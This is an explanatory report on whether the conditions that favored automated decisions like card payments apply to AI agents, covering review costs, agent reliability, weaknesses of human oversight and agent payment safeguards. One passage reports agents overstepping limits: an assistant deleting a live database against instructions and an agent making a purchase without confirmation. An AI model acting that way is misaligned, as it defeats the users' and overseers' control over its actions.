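# Whether the conditions that favored fully automated decisions carry over to AI agents

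## What full automation means and the five conditions said to favor it

A decision is fully automated when a machine makes it and carries it out without a person approving it first. Card payments, much of electronic trading and most online advertising work this way. In online advertising, for example, software picks the advertisement for each visitor while the page loads. Most organizations still want a person to approve decisions about hiring, large contracts and medical treatment.

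A common explanation of the difference names five conditions. The automated decisions had to be made quickly, firms faced them in enormous numbers, each could lose only a little, outcomes came back quickly, and the inputs arrived in a standard form. The explanation predates today's AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, web services and messages. Whether it applies to them depends first on what each condition means, and the published versions are less precise than they seem.

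### Deciding, advising and flagging

An automated decision system makes a decision and carries it out itself, such as by setting a price, granting a loan or rerouting a truck. Earlier "decision support" tools, which managers began to use in the 1970s, helped them analyze data. According to *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, a 2005 article by Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris in MIT Sloan Management Review, managers using these tools still made the decision and then carried it out with separate software, if software could help at all.

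In many real systems, a machine settles the ordinary cases and sends the suspicious ones to people. The ordinary cases are still fully automated, however many investigators the firm employs. In the rest of this report, "human review" means that a person examines a particular decision and can change it before it takes effect. Investigating a flagged payment the day after it went through is useful, but it doesn't count as human review of that payment.

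A person's presence alone does not amount to review either. Under California's regulations on automated decisions, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the machine's output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading would not meet this standard. The final version of the regulations kept this carve-out, according to a summary by another law firm, Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

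Full automation also does not require machine learning. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguishes software that applies rules people wrote, software that imitates people's past judgments, and software that learns rules from data about outcomes. Each kind can run with or without a person approving the result, and a single card payment may pass through more than one.

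### A card payment from swipe to answer

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes what typically happens when a shopper puts a card into a terminal, say to buy $80 shoes. The terminal queries a server at the card issuer to check the PIN, the number of attempts, whether the card is active, the available balance and the spending limit. If any check fails, the request is denied. If all succeed, the request is checked against blocking rules, which are if-then statements written by fraud investigators. One such rule might deny any internet purchase from an unsecured website. These rules use only data from the request, not the cardholder's history, because they have to run in milliseconds. A request that triggers none of them is approved.

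Other designs use a statistical model earlier. In the kind of system that *ARMS* (2020) aims to improve, a model scores the transaction for risk, and hand-written rules then use the score to accept it, decline it or raise an alert. Every design has to work quickly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for the real-time check at a hundred milliseconds. It adds that designers tune this check to avoid blocking genuine customers, and accept that it will miss much fraud.

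After a payment is authorized, slower software compares it with the cardholder's habits and scores its risk of fraud. A purchase on one continent less than an hour after a purchase on another might score 0.95 out of 1. The riskiest payments go to human investigators, who call the cardholder, label the payment genuine or fraudulent, and block the card if necessary. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, they can check only a few alerts a day. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) explains that the work is slow, complex and costly because specialists consult many internal and external sources and may have to reach the account owner.

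### The five conditions

A decision has a *need for speed* when it loses value quickly while someone waits for it. The shopper at the terminal will not wait an hour, and no person can read a case in a hundred milliseconds. This need is stricter than a manager's general wish for quick answers.

*High volume* means that the firm makes the same kind of decision very many times. Visa (2025) counted 329 billion transactions on its cards in fiscal year 2025, an average of 901 million a day. Reviewing one day's transactions by hand, at five minutes each, would take over nine million people working eight-hour shifts.

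A *small bounded loss per decision* means that the usual error costs little and that something caps the worst one, though writers often mention only the first requirement. Visa's total volume of $17 trillion works out at roughly $50 a transaction, and the balance and spending limit cap the loss from a single approval. The cap applies to each payment, not to the total a thief can take across several. Nguyen and colleagues found that about two thirds of compromised accounts had at least four further transactions within a day of the first fraud. Small losses also add up. Fraud on cards issued in Europe's single payments area came to €1.8 billion in 2018.

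*Fast outcome feedback* is information that shows whether a past decision was right and arrives soon enough to be useful. The card example fits this condition less well than its reputation suggests. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the bank had blocked only 1% of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. It had blocked a large majority within a week to ten days, though some cardholders report a fraud weeks later. Feedback in this case takes days, which is still fast compared with a loan that may take years to go bad.

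Inputs are *standardized* when each case arrives in fixed fields with agreed meanings, so a machine can compare it with earlier cases. Each transaction in the same dataset had 30 such fields, including the amount. The researchers used these to calculate further features, such as a cardholder's spending in one country over the last 24 hours.

A drawback of fixed fields is that they leave out any evidence that has no field. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment of whether sick people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. One field covered foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer with any discretion would have seen at once that this was absurd.

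### Where the list comes from

No single publication contains all five conditions in this form. In CIO's *Decision Evolution*, Davenport summarized his research with Harris: companies mostly used automated systems for decisions they made frequently and very rapidly, with information available online, in fairly structured domains whose decision factors were well understood. This list doesn't mention the consequences of a mistake. Government Executive's *Does Not Compute* (2005) lists conditions under which automation works less well: too little reliable data, criteria that no one has defined and quantified, decisions too rare to repay the investment, and people who do not trust a formula to do the job.

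The cost of mistakes is central to *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), in which Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems, places decisions on a chart with two axes. One axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems do, and the other is the cost per error. A line called the "automation frontier" divides the chart. It slopes upward because the more an error costs, the more predictable the problem has to be before a machine should handle it alone. High-frequency trading falls on the automated side despite its poor predictability, because each error costs little. Diabetes prediction falls on the human side because the best systems of the time still made too many costly errors. A change in liability law can move a problem across the line without any change in the technology.

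*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) asked which tasks suited machine learning, which is a different question from whether anyone should check the results. Its eight criteria favor tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, large digital data sets, clear feedback with definable goals, and a tolerance for error. The tasks should also not change quickly or require detailed explanation, physical dexterity, or long chains of reasoning. The last criterion is out of date, since current AI agents routinely work through long chains of reasoning, but the paper did tie its criteria to the machine learning of its day.

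*Automated decision-making* (Ivanov, 2022) comes closest to listing all five conditions. Ivanov would leave people "out of the loop" for quick, standardized, frequent decisions that have a well-defined context and low negative consequences. He argues that complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person's participation, and that decisions demanding high transparency should be left entirely to people. He does not include feedback among the characteristics that favor taking people out.

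| Condition | Davenport, CIO | Dhar | Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | very rapid decisions | not listed | not listed | quick decisions |
| High volume | frequent decisions | not listed | large data sets of past cases | frequent decisions |
| Small bounded loss | not listed | low cost per error | tolerance for error | low negative consequences |
| Fast outcome feedback | not listed | only through predictability | clear feedback and metrics | not listed |
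| Standardized inputs | structured, online information | only through predictability | well-defined inputs and outputs | standardized, well-defined context |

The lists differ in which conditions they include and in how those conditions combine. Most read as checklists, on which a decision qualifies if it has the right features. Dhar's chart is a trade-off, in which errors with minor consequences make up for bad predictions. The difference matters a good deal for a decision that meets only three of the five conditions.

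The sources also rely on different evidence. Davenport and Harris spent a year studying automated systems across industries, but studying those systems cannot by itself show that the same conditions were absent wherever companies kept people involved in decisions. Dhar drew on 25 years of building prediction systems, and Ivanov's paper is conceptual.

All the lists also contain little about whether a machine should make the decision at all. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats that question as prior to accuracy, because a decision about a person exercises power over that person, who may reasonably expect reasons and a chance to correct mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criterion about explanations and Ivanov's remark about transparency touch on the question, but the five conditions omit it.

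### A test for dropping review

A simple inequality shows how the conditions trade off against one another. It is a simplification made for the present discussion, not a published result. A firm that looks only at its own costs will drop human review when

(e_a − e_r) × L < c + d

Here e_a is the share of decisions that are wrong when the machine decides alone, and e_r is the share that are wrong with review. L is the firm's average loss per error, c is the cost of reviewing one decision, and d is the cost of the delay that review causes. The left side is what review saves on an average decision, and the right side is what it costs. L excludes harm to anyone other than the firm, which is a serious omission in some industries.

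Suppose a firm handles purchases of $80 each, and review would prevent errors in 0.2% of them, each of which would lose the full $80. Review then saves an average of $0.16 per purchase (0.002 × $80). If it costs $3 per purchase, the firm should drop it, even without counting the customers who leave because of the wait. For contracts worth $200,000 each, where review would prevent errors that lose the full amount in 5% of cases, it saves an average of $10,000 per contract. If it costs $500 per contract, the firm should keep it unless the delay costs more than $9,500.

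Whether a firm should drop review depends on how many errors review prevents as well as on the size of the stakes. If the machine improved until review prevented errors in only 0.2% of the contracts, review would save an average of $400 per contract and cost $500, so the same firm would let the machine sign $200,000 contracts by itself. Under a rearranged version of the test, a firm can drop review as long as L is less than (c + d) / (e_a − e_r). The tolerable loss rises as the gap between the error rates shrinks, which is in effect a version of Dhar's frontier.

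Three of the conditions affect terms in the inequality. A need for speed raises d. A small loss lowers L, and a bound on the loss makes L possible to estimate, since an average of past cases is a poor guide if the next error could be a thousand times larger. Standardized inputs narrow the gap between e_a and e_r, because a reviewer has little to add when the fields hold everything relevant, though a reviewer may add a lot if they omit something like the missing foot.

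Feedback supplies the labeled cases from which a machine learns, and so lowers e_a. It also lets the firm measure e_a and e_r. A firm without feedback may still drop review, but it must guess the left side of the inequality.

Volume is the odd one out, because the inequality concerns a single decision, and multiplying both sides by a million changes nothing. It matters because someone has to build the system first. If that costs F and the firm makes N decisions, automation pays only when

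N × [c + d − (e_a − e_r) × L] > F

If F is $10 million and delay is ignored, dropping review on the $80 purchases saves $2.84 each, so the firm recovers its money after about 3.5 million purchases. A bank that authorizes a million purchases a day would reach that number in four days. On the contracts, even with the improved machine, the saving is $100 each, so the firm would need 100,000 contracts, which would take 2,500 years at 40 a year. Government Executive made this point about decisions too rare to warrant the investment. Higher volume can also reduce errors by providing more training data. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell observe that spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive faster than spam changes.

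The same arithmetic explains why firms flag some cases for review. The 0.2% figure is an average, and a few payments look very suspicious. If review would prevent errors in 10% of those, it would save $8 on average for each $80 payment, which is more than the $3 it costs.

### Agents and open-ended tasks

Card authorization is the same decision made repeatedly, with the same fields and a short list of permitted answers. In an open-ended task, no one has fixed the steps, inputs or measure of success in advance. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to find a cheaper packaging supplier and move its orders there. The agent searches the web, writes to suppliers, compares quotes that arrive in different formats, and perhaps accepts one. No one specified those steps beforehand, or said whether "cheaper" should take into account boxes that collapse in transit.

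For such a task, it is unclear what counts as one decision. A person could approve the agent's plan, every message it sends, or only the final contract, and the error rates, the loss and the cost of review would differ in each case. "Delegation" means giving a decision to an AI system, with or without later checks, so it covers all of these arrangements as well as full automation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that a request can leave an agent free to pursue sub-tasks as it sees fit or can prescribe the work much more narrowly.

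That paper also gives a newer list of characteristics that matter when delegating a task, including criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility. Criticality largely overlaps with the loss per error. Verifiability is related to feedback but differs from it, because a computer can check a mathematical proof or formally specified code directly, without waiting to see what happens in the world. Reversibility is absent from all four older lists, though it directly affects L, since an error the firm can undo tomorrow causes a smaller loss than one it cannot undo. The paper also predicts that agents will delegate to one another, and an agent may pass part of a job to a specialist model. The manager who approved the search for a new supplier might then not know which system chose the boxes.

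## The view that open-ended work will keep people deciding

One view is that the five conditions are real limits on what firms can safely automate, and that most of the work people hope to give agents does not meet them. Choosing a bad packaging supplier can cost a firm far more than approving a bad card payment, the damage may take months to appear, and each search for a supplier is different. People who hold this view expect firms to keep making these decisions themselves, even as agents get much better.

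### Slow adoption where errors are costly

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which had large effects, but only as fast as people and organizations could adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

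The risk of serious errors slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They argue that a major reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

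The list of 50 is weaker evidence about human review than it looks, because it shows organizations avoiding complicated models, and a simple model can also decide without a person. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein observed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that algorithms had largely replaced loan officers in approving personal loans, even though feedback on loans is slow.

The essay's argument from self-driving cars applies more directly to agents. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because a lost game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because each round could expand only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even booking travel is costly enough to make learning on the job awkward for an agent. Much of what an agent would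 need to learn is also unwritten knowledge inside organizations that may not want to share it. If they are right, the five conditions are not independent, because a high loss per error limits how many unsupervised attempts a firm will risk, which in turn limits the feedback that would reduce errors.

Better models alone therefore won't remove the obstacle. In a later guide to the essay, the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that we should expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. A striking new model is thus poor evidence against the view, and what firms let it do unchecked would be better evidence.

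### Reliability and the length of the wait

In a keynote published in the same newsletter, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that for now an agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, used where stakes are high, and automated. A card authorization system, for example, is not general-purpose, and an agent that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check is not fully automated.

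The obstacle in this account is reliability, which differs from average accuracy. Two agents may each complete 70% of their tasks, but one always succeeds on the same 70%, while the other has a 30% chance of failing any task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a consistency score that distinguishes them. A tester runs each task several times, calculates its success rate p, and averages (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. The first agent scores 1, because its p is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0.16.

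Suppose each agent handles 100 jobs and fails 30 of them, and each check costs $500. Once the firm knows which jobs the consistent agent fails, it can check only those 30, for $15,000. It must check all 100 of the erratic agent's jobs, for $50,000, to find the same number of failures, unless that agent reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

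In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the study, the researchers concede that agents would be 100% reliable in three years if their reliability kept improving at its current rate. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

If they are right, the review test can be used to estimate how long review would last. With the earlier example's $200,000 contracts and $500 reviews, and ignoring delay, review costs more than it saves once it prevents errors in fewer than 0.25% of cases ($500 / $200,000). Reaching that point from 5% takes a twentyfold improvement, or about 1.3 of these equally hard tenfold steps. For $20 million contracts with the same review cost, it takes about 3.3 steps. Each tenfold increase in the stakes keeps the reviewer in place for one more step, so on these assumptions review lasts much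 longer for expensive decisions but still ends eventually.

### Kind and wicked places to learn

A second line of argument starts from how people learn to make good decisions. Kahneman, who had spent much of his career exposing bad intuitions, and Klein, who had studied good ones, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but ended up agreeing on two requirements. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid clues, and the expert needs long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses, for example, could spot infections in newborns before the blood tests came back, whereas people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events have no such clues to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

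The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is absent or biased, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Meteorologists work in a kind environment. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's best example of a wicked environment, in which an early 20th-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

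This argument applies to machines as well as people. A model trained on that doctor's records would have learned to predict typhoid very well and been just as useless. Epic's sepsis tool had a similar flaw, because its test data contained a clue that came from doctors' own suspicions. An agent that chooses suppliers might also face a wicked environment. The firm records the saving on the day the agent switches suppliers, customers complain about crushed boxes months later to another department, and nobody finds out how the rejected suppliers would have performed.

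The manager who judges the agent also has to learn, from much the same feedback. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals become overconfident when they get ample feedback on short-term tasks and then take on longer-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A manager who has read 50 accurate summaries of suppliers' quotes has good evidence about the agent's summaries, but not about whether it should sign a two-year contract. A new version of the underlying model may make even the evidence about summaries out of date.

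Kahneman and Klein themselves cite evidence that seriously complicates this view, a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The rules had an advantage in noisy, unpredictable situations, where people struggle to detect weak clues and apply them inconsistently. A bad environment for learning is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a person.

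But those rules succeeded partly because of conditions that open-ended work rarely meets. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm include a reliable, measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. The rules also outperformed people largely because they were consistent, while agents built on language models can behave differently each time they run. The studies don't show that an agent would choose suppliers better than an experienced buyer, or that the buyer chooses well.

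### What the view predicts

If the conditions are real constraints, delegation should grow first in narrow tasks whose results a firm can check and undo, such as sorting incoming invoices or drafting replies. Human review should persist for costly, irreversible decisions with slow feedback, even after several generations of better models. Princeton researchers make a similar distinction in their guidance for organizations that use agents. They say moderate reliability may be enough when people review the output, but they consider a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automated customer service or database management.

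Early practice fits this pattern. A December 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Berkeley and IBM, as reported in The Optimistic Iconoclast's *Issue #26*, found that 68% of teams with agents in production allowed them at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. But the survey is a year old, and caution with a new tool would produce the same figure. Wharton's *Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026) argues that agents already work and that the main barriers to adoption are now psychological. If so, the limits should loosen as people get used to agents, even if the consequences of errors and the speed of feedback stay the same.

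Agents now work alone for much longer than they used to. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This doesn't refute the prediction, because a person can still inspect a week's work before it takes effect. The view would be much harder to defend if firms let agents sign large contracts that no person had read and did not come to regret it.

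### Whether the reviewer adds anything

Decades of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators give reason to doubt that a reviewer will catch the agent's mistakes, as the argument so far has assumed. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. Experts do this as readily as novices, and training helps little. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour. People stay more alert when the machine is plainly unreliable, so the worst case is a machine that is very good but not perfect. A second reviewer may not help, since people who share a task often put in less effort.

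Much of this research concerns people watching equipment in real time, which is different from reading a proposed contract. But office workers sometimes defer to software too. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes caseworkers at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania who were tempted to move their estimates of risk toward the software's.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the objection. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call human approval of every AI action an extreme form of oversight. They expect that in most scenarios the person would end up approving actions without real review, or the system would lose to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, live monitoring, tight limits on what a system can access, and rules for passing risky cases to a person. Their position is therefore weaker than the view that people will keep deciding. If an agent's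 orders go out while someone watches a dashboard, those orders are fully automated, however closely people control the agent's goals and permissions.

In the review test, the savings depend heavily on how much the reviewer defers to the agent. If a reviewer catches a share r of the agent's errors and introduces none, then e_r = (1 − r) × e_a, and review saves r × e_a × L on an average decision. If an agent gets 10% of $200,000 contracts wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review saves $10,000 per contract, as in the earlier example. If the agent improves until it gets only 1% wrong, a reviewer who still catches half of the errors saves $1,000 per contract, enough to justify a $500 review, but one who has come to trust the agent and catches only a tenth saves just $200. A firm should therefore drop review sooner when its reviewers defer to the agent. It may not notice when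 it reaches that point, because skimming costs little, and it may keep a $50 review that saves $200 and tell everyone that people are in charge.

The usual reply is that firms should improve review, and a few methods have some support. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people deferred less when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Firms can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert, or divide the work so that reviewers never see a machine's verdict on their own cases. In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer described a system that divided the work this way. Its software could accept simple claims but not decline them, and staff decided every claim it did not accept.

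Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements for effective oversight of agents: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing enough of its actions, having real control over them, and intervening in time. The researchers studied audits after the fact, live monitoring, and steering, which means setting an agent's task and permissions in advance. They judged all three necessary but limited. In the terms of the review test, steering mostly lowers e_a and L. An audit comes too late to lower e_r for the decision it examines, though it may improve later decisions.

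Better review lowers e_r but usually costs more. Suppose that planting errors and allowing more reading time bring the reviewer back to catching half the mistakes, at $800 per contract. If the agent gets 1% of contracts wrong, review saves an average of $1,000 per contract and is worth keeping. Once the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, review saves $500, which is less than it costs. The reply therefore holds until agents become accurate enough, which takes longer where more money is at stake.

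Human review works best when the reviewer knows something the agent was not told. A buyer who has heard that the firm will change its bottle size in the spring can immediately reject a two-year order for boxes, even if the agent rarely makes other mistakes. A reviewer who has only the information the agent had must learn to catch its mistakes, and slow feedback on suppliers hampers the reviewer as much as the agent. Deliberately planted errors give the reviewer quick, clear feedback, but only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

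## The view that the conditions can be built for agents

A more optimistic view is that people can build these conditions for agents, as they did for card payments, which did not begin with fixed fields, small losses and a way to get the money back. On this view, open-ended work lacks the conditions today mostly because nobody has finished building them.

### How card payments got their conditions

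Buying on credit was once open-ended too. A shopkeeper decided whether to trust a customer based on whatever the shopkeeper knew, and a bad debt could be almost any size. Card networks replaced that judgment with a standard message, and banks added spending limits. Chargebacks let a cardholder's bank take the money back after a dispute, so an approval was no longer final. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the merchant ultimately bears the loss unless it can produce enough evidence that the payment was authorized.

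Some of these conditions were in place before the card industry removed review, and others came later. In the United States, Congress capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50 in 1970, and the network that became Visa switched on electronic authorization in 1973. Cardholders gained a statutory right to dispute billing errors in 1974, and the international standard for card messages followed in 1987. This history is good evidence that people can build the conditions, but weaker evidence that they will do so before they automate the decisions.

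### A substitute for each missing condition

Proponents have a substitute for most of what agents' work lacks, and each one affects a term in the review test.

| What the work lacks | Proposed substitute | Effect in the review test |
|---|---|---|
| Fast outcome feedback | automatic tests | lowers e_a and helps to measure it |
| Acts the firm can undo | sandboxes and rollback | lowers L |
| A bound on the loss | spending and permission limits | caps L |
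| Standardized cases | a long task split into checkable steps | lowers e_a |
| Enough human reviewers | AI reviewers | lowers e_a before any person looks |

High volume is easier to create, because an agent can make a great many decisions cheaply. Speed is less straightforward, because an agent's ability to act quickly does not make a decision urgent. A supplier's quote, for example, may stay valid for days. Agents' speed is the premise of a white paper on safeguards for agents in finance, which Singapore's monetary authority and a group of financial firms published in July 2026. According to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*, the premise is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene, so institutions need automatic checkpoints.

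A large part of the case rests on splitting tasks into steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, explains why. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. The paper calls this an upper bound, which is right if one error causes others, but the success rate can be higher if errors cluster in the same few runs.

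Now suppose that an automatic test follows each step and catches 90% of failures, and that the agent retries the step once when the test catches a failure. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 99.3%, and the same agent completes the whole task 86% of the time. If the test catches only half of the failures, the agent completes the task 59% of the time.

An agent can safely try again only if its first attempt did nothing permanent, so the tests depend on sandboxes and rollback. A sandbox keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, and rollback restores an earlier state. An agent can reorganize a copy of the firm's order database repeatedly, and the firm can keep the version that passes. An email to a supplier can't be rolled back, so the firm can only hold the message until a check is complete or remove the agent's permission to send it.

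Something other than the agent has to enforce those permissions. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Proponents can fairly blame how the systems were built in both cases. A database can be set up to reject delete commands from the agent, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

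### One purchase from request to receipt

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google introduced in 2025, combines several of these measures. Its designers begin by observing that today's payment systems are built for a person clicking "buy". Suppose a buyer at a firm asks an agent to order a trial batch of boxes. The amounts and limits in this example follow the sample purchase in AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

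First, the agent drafts two "mandates", one stating what it may buy and the other how it may pay. The payment mandate allows at most $200, to one named merchant, within one hour. A separate program, which must not use a language model, shows the buyer both mandates and confirms the buyer's identity, perhaps with a fingerprint. It then signs the mandates, and the buyer can leave.

The agent fills a cart on the merchant's site, and the merchant signs a record of the cart's contents and price, $199. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check the purchase before the agent's key can sign anything. The agent then signs mandates for that exact cart. The company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment against the buyer's limits and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the cart against the limits on what the agent may buy, and the payment processor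 confirms that the payment belongs to that cart.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, even at a company that uses a language model for its other work. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, if a limit remains unresolved, the merchant or the credential company can return an error and bring the buyer back to approve the purchase. Otherwise the payment goes through and the agent receives signed receipts.

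This purchase counts as full automation because no person approved it, although a person set its limits. The agent did the open-ended work of finding the boxes. The payment used fixed fields, regardless of how well language models handle the free-form quotes that came before it.

The protocol offers less help if the boxes turn out to be flimsy. Its signed records can serve as evidence of what the buyer authorized, but it does not cover settling the dispute. US law protects consumers unevenly. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), one statute presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent credentials, even if the agent then exceeded its instructions. Credit card law lets a consumer dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed. In April 2026, American Express announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune,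 2026). This resembles the $50 cap of 1970, but American Express offered it voluntarily.

Much of the rest is unfinished. Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in 2025 that merchants without an accepted proof of authorization would use their existing fraud controls, which block agents. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Such resistance is to be expected if the conditions matter and nobody has fully built them yet, so it doesn't show that they can't be built.

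### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Even with these measures, a firm has to decide when to stop checking. An international consensus on AI safety from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with contributors from AI companies, governments and universities, proposes that agents earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability. A firm would first require approval at defined points, based on the risk and reversibility of each action, and relax the requirement as the agent's record improved.

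*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure. An agent gains autonomy separately for each skill, so it might summarize quotes on its own but still need approval to accept one. Gaining autonomy requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorization, but the agent loses it automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) proposes similar levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code that a person applies to releasing code within a set policy. An agent would move down a level if, for example, an upgraded model did worse on replayed tests. This partly answers the worry that a new model makes a manager's evidence out of date.

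An agent's good record in one job is weak evidence that it will be reliable in another, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes tying each claim of reliability to a stated level of autonomy, setting, kind of action and set of controls.

The number of error-free decisions a firm needs to see before it drops review depends on how much review costs relative to the loss from an error. As a rule of thumb, if an agent makes no errors in N decisions, there is 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/N. If an agent makes $200 purchases that cost $3 each to review, every error loses the full amount, review would catch every error, and delay costs nothing, the firm can drop review once the error rate is below 1.5%. An error-free record of 200 purchases is enough to show that. For the $200,000 contracts in the earlier example, the error rate must be below 0.25%,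 which takes 1,200 error-free contracts to show, or 30 years at 40 contracts a year.

*Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, thinks consumers will have to gain confidence in agents by using them. He is probably right about consumers, but their confidence can grow much faster than the evidence that agents are reliable. Ten good purchases in a row are still compatible with an error rate of about 26%.

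Before letting an agent award contracts, a firm can test it on old ones or run it in "shadow mode", in which the agent proposes and a person decides. These methods quickly show how often the agent agrees with the buyer, but not whether a rejected supplier would have done better. A firm could also replace one two-year contract with monthly orders. It would then have 24 decisions instead of one, with less to lose on each and faster feedback, though it may lose the discount for a long commitment.

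### The comparison with ordinary human decisions

*Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?*, a quickly written post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that software should be compared with the human decisions it would replace, rather than with the standard used so far, an agent that almost never makes a mistake. Its examples of decisions that software could improve include which job to take, which medical treatment to have and which suppliers a company should use. The author concedes that making any of these decisions really well would be very hard, but argues that "the bar is often really, really low" because the usual alternative is a mediocre human decision, sometimes made after a lot of grief.

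The author guesses, very roughly, that $100 billion of engineering over 20 years could produce systems that beat most people at their top 10,000 decisions each year. These systems would start by making suggestions and gradually take over the decisions, much as cars have moved from driver assistance toward driving themselves.

The review test can easily include the cost of human slowness. Suppose a new supplier would save a firm $2,000 a week, and having a buyer review the choice delays the switch by three weeks, which costs $6,000. If the review costs another $500 and a bad choice loses $50,000, the firm does better without the buyer unless review lowers the error rate by more than 13 percentage points ($6,500 / $50,000).

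The claim that people decide badly needs more evidence than the post gives. The post relies mainly on Kahneman's writing about simple algorithms, which need a clear measure of success. How people choose a dentist is also weak evidence of how an experienced buyer decides.

Even if the agent clearly chose better than the buyer, that would not settle whether to drop review, because a buyer who would choose worse alone may still notice that the boxes are the wrong size. Comparing the agent with people is most useful when they would otherwise decide without help, or when reviewers overrule so many good choices that this cancels out the benefit of catching mistakes.

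### Sums, tests and shared mistakes

A limit on each purchase does not limit total spending, whether the spender is an agent or a card thief. In AP2, a mandate that permits repeat purchases can carry a total budget, and a payment fails if it would push the total over that budget. The payments company Dakota's system can give each payee a separate budget, so adding a payee would raise the total an agent can spend without changing any amount that a person approved. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

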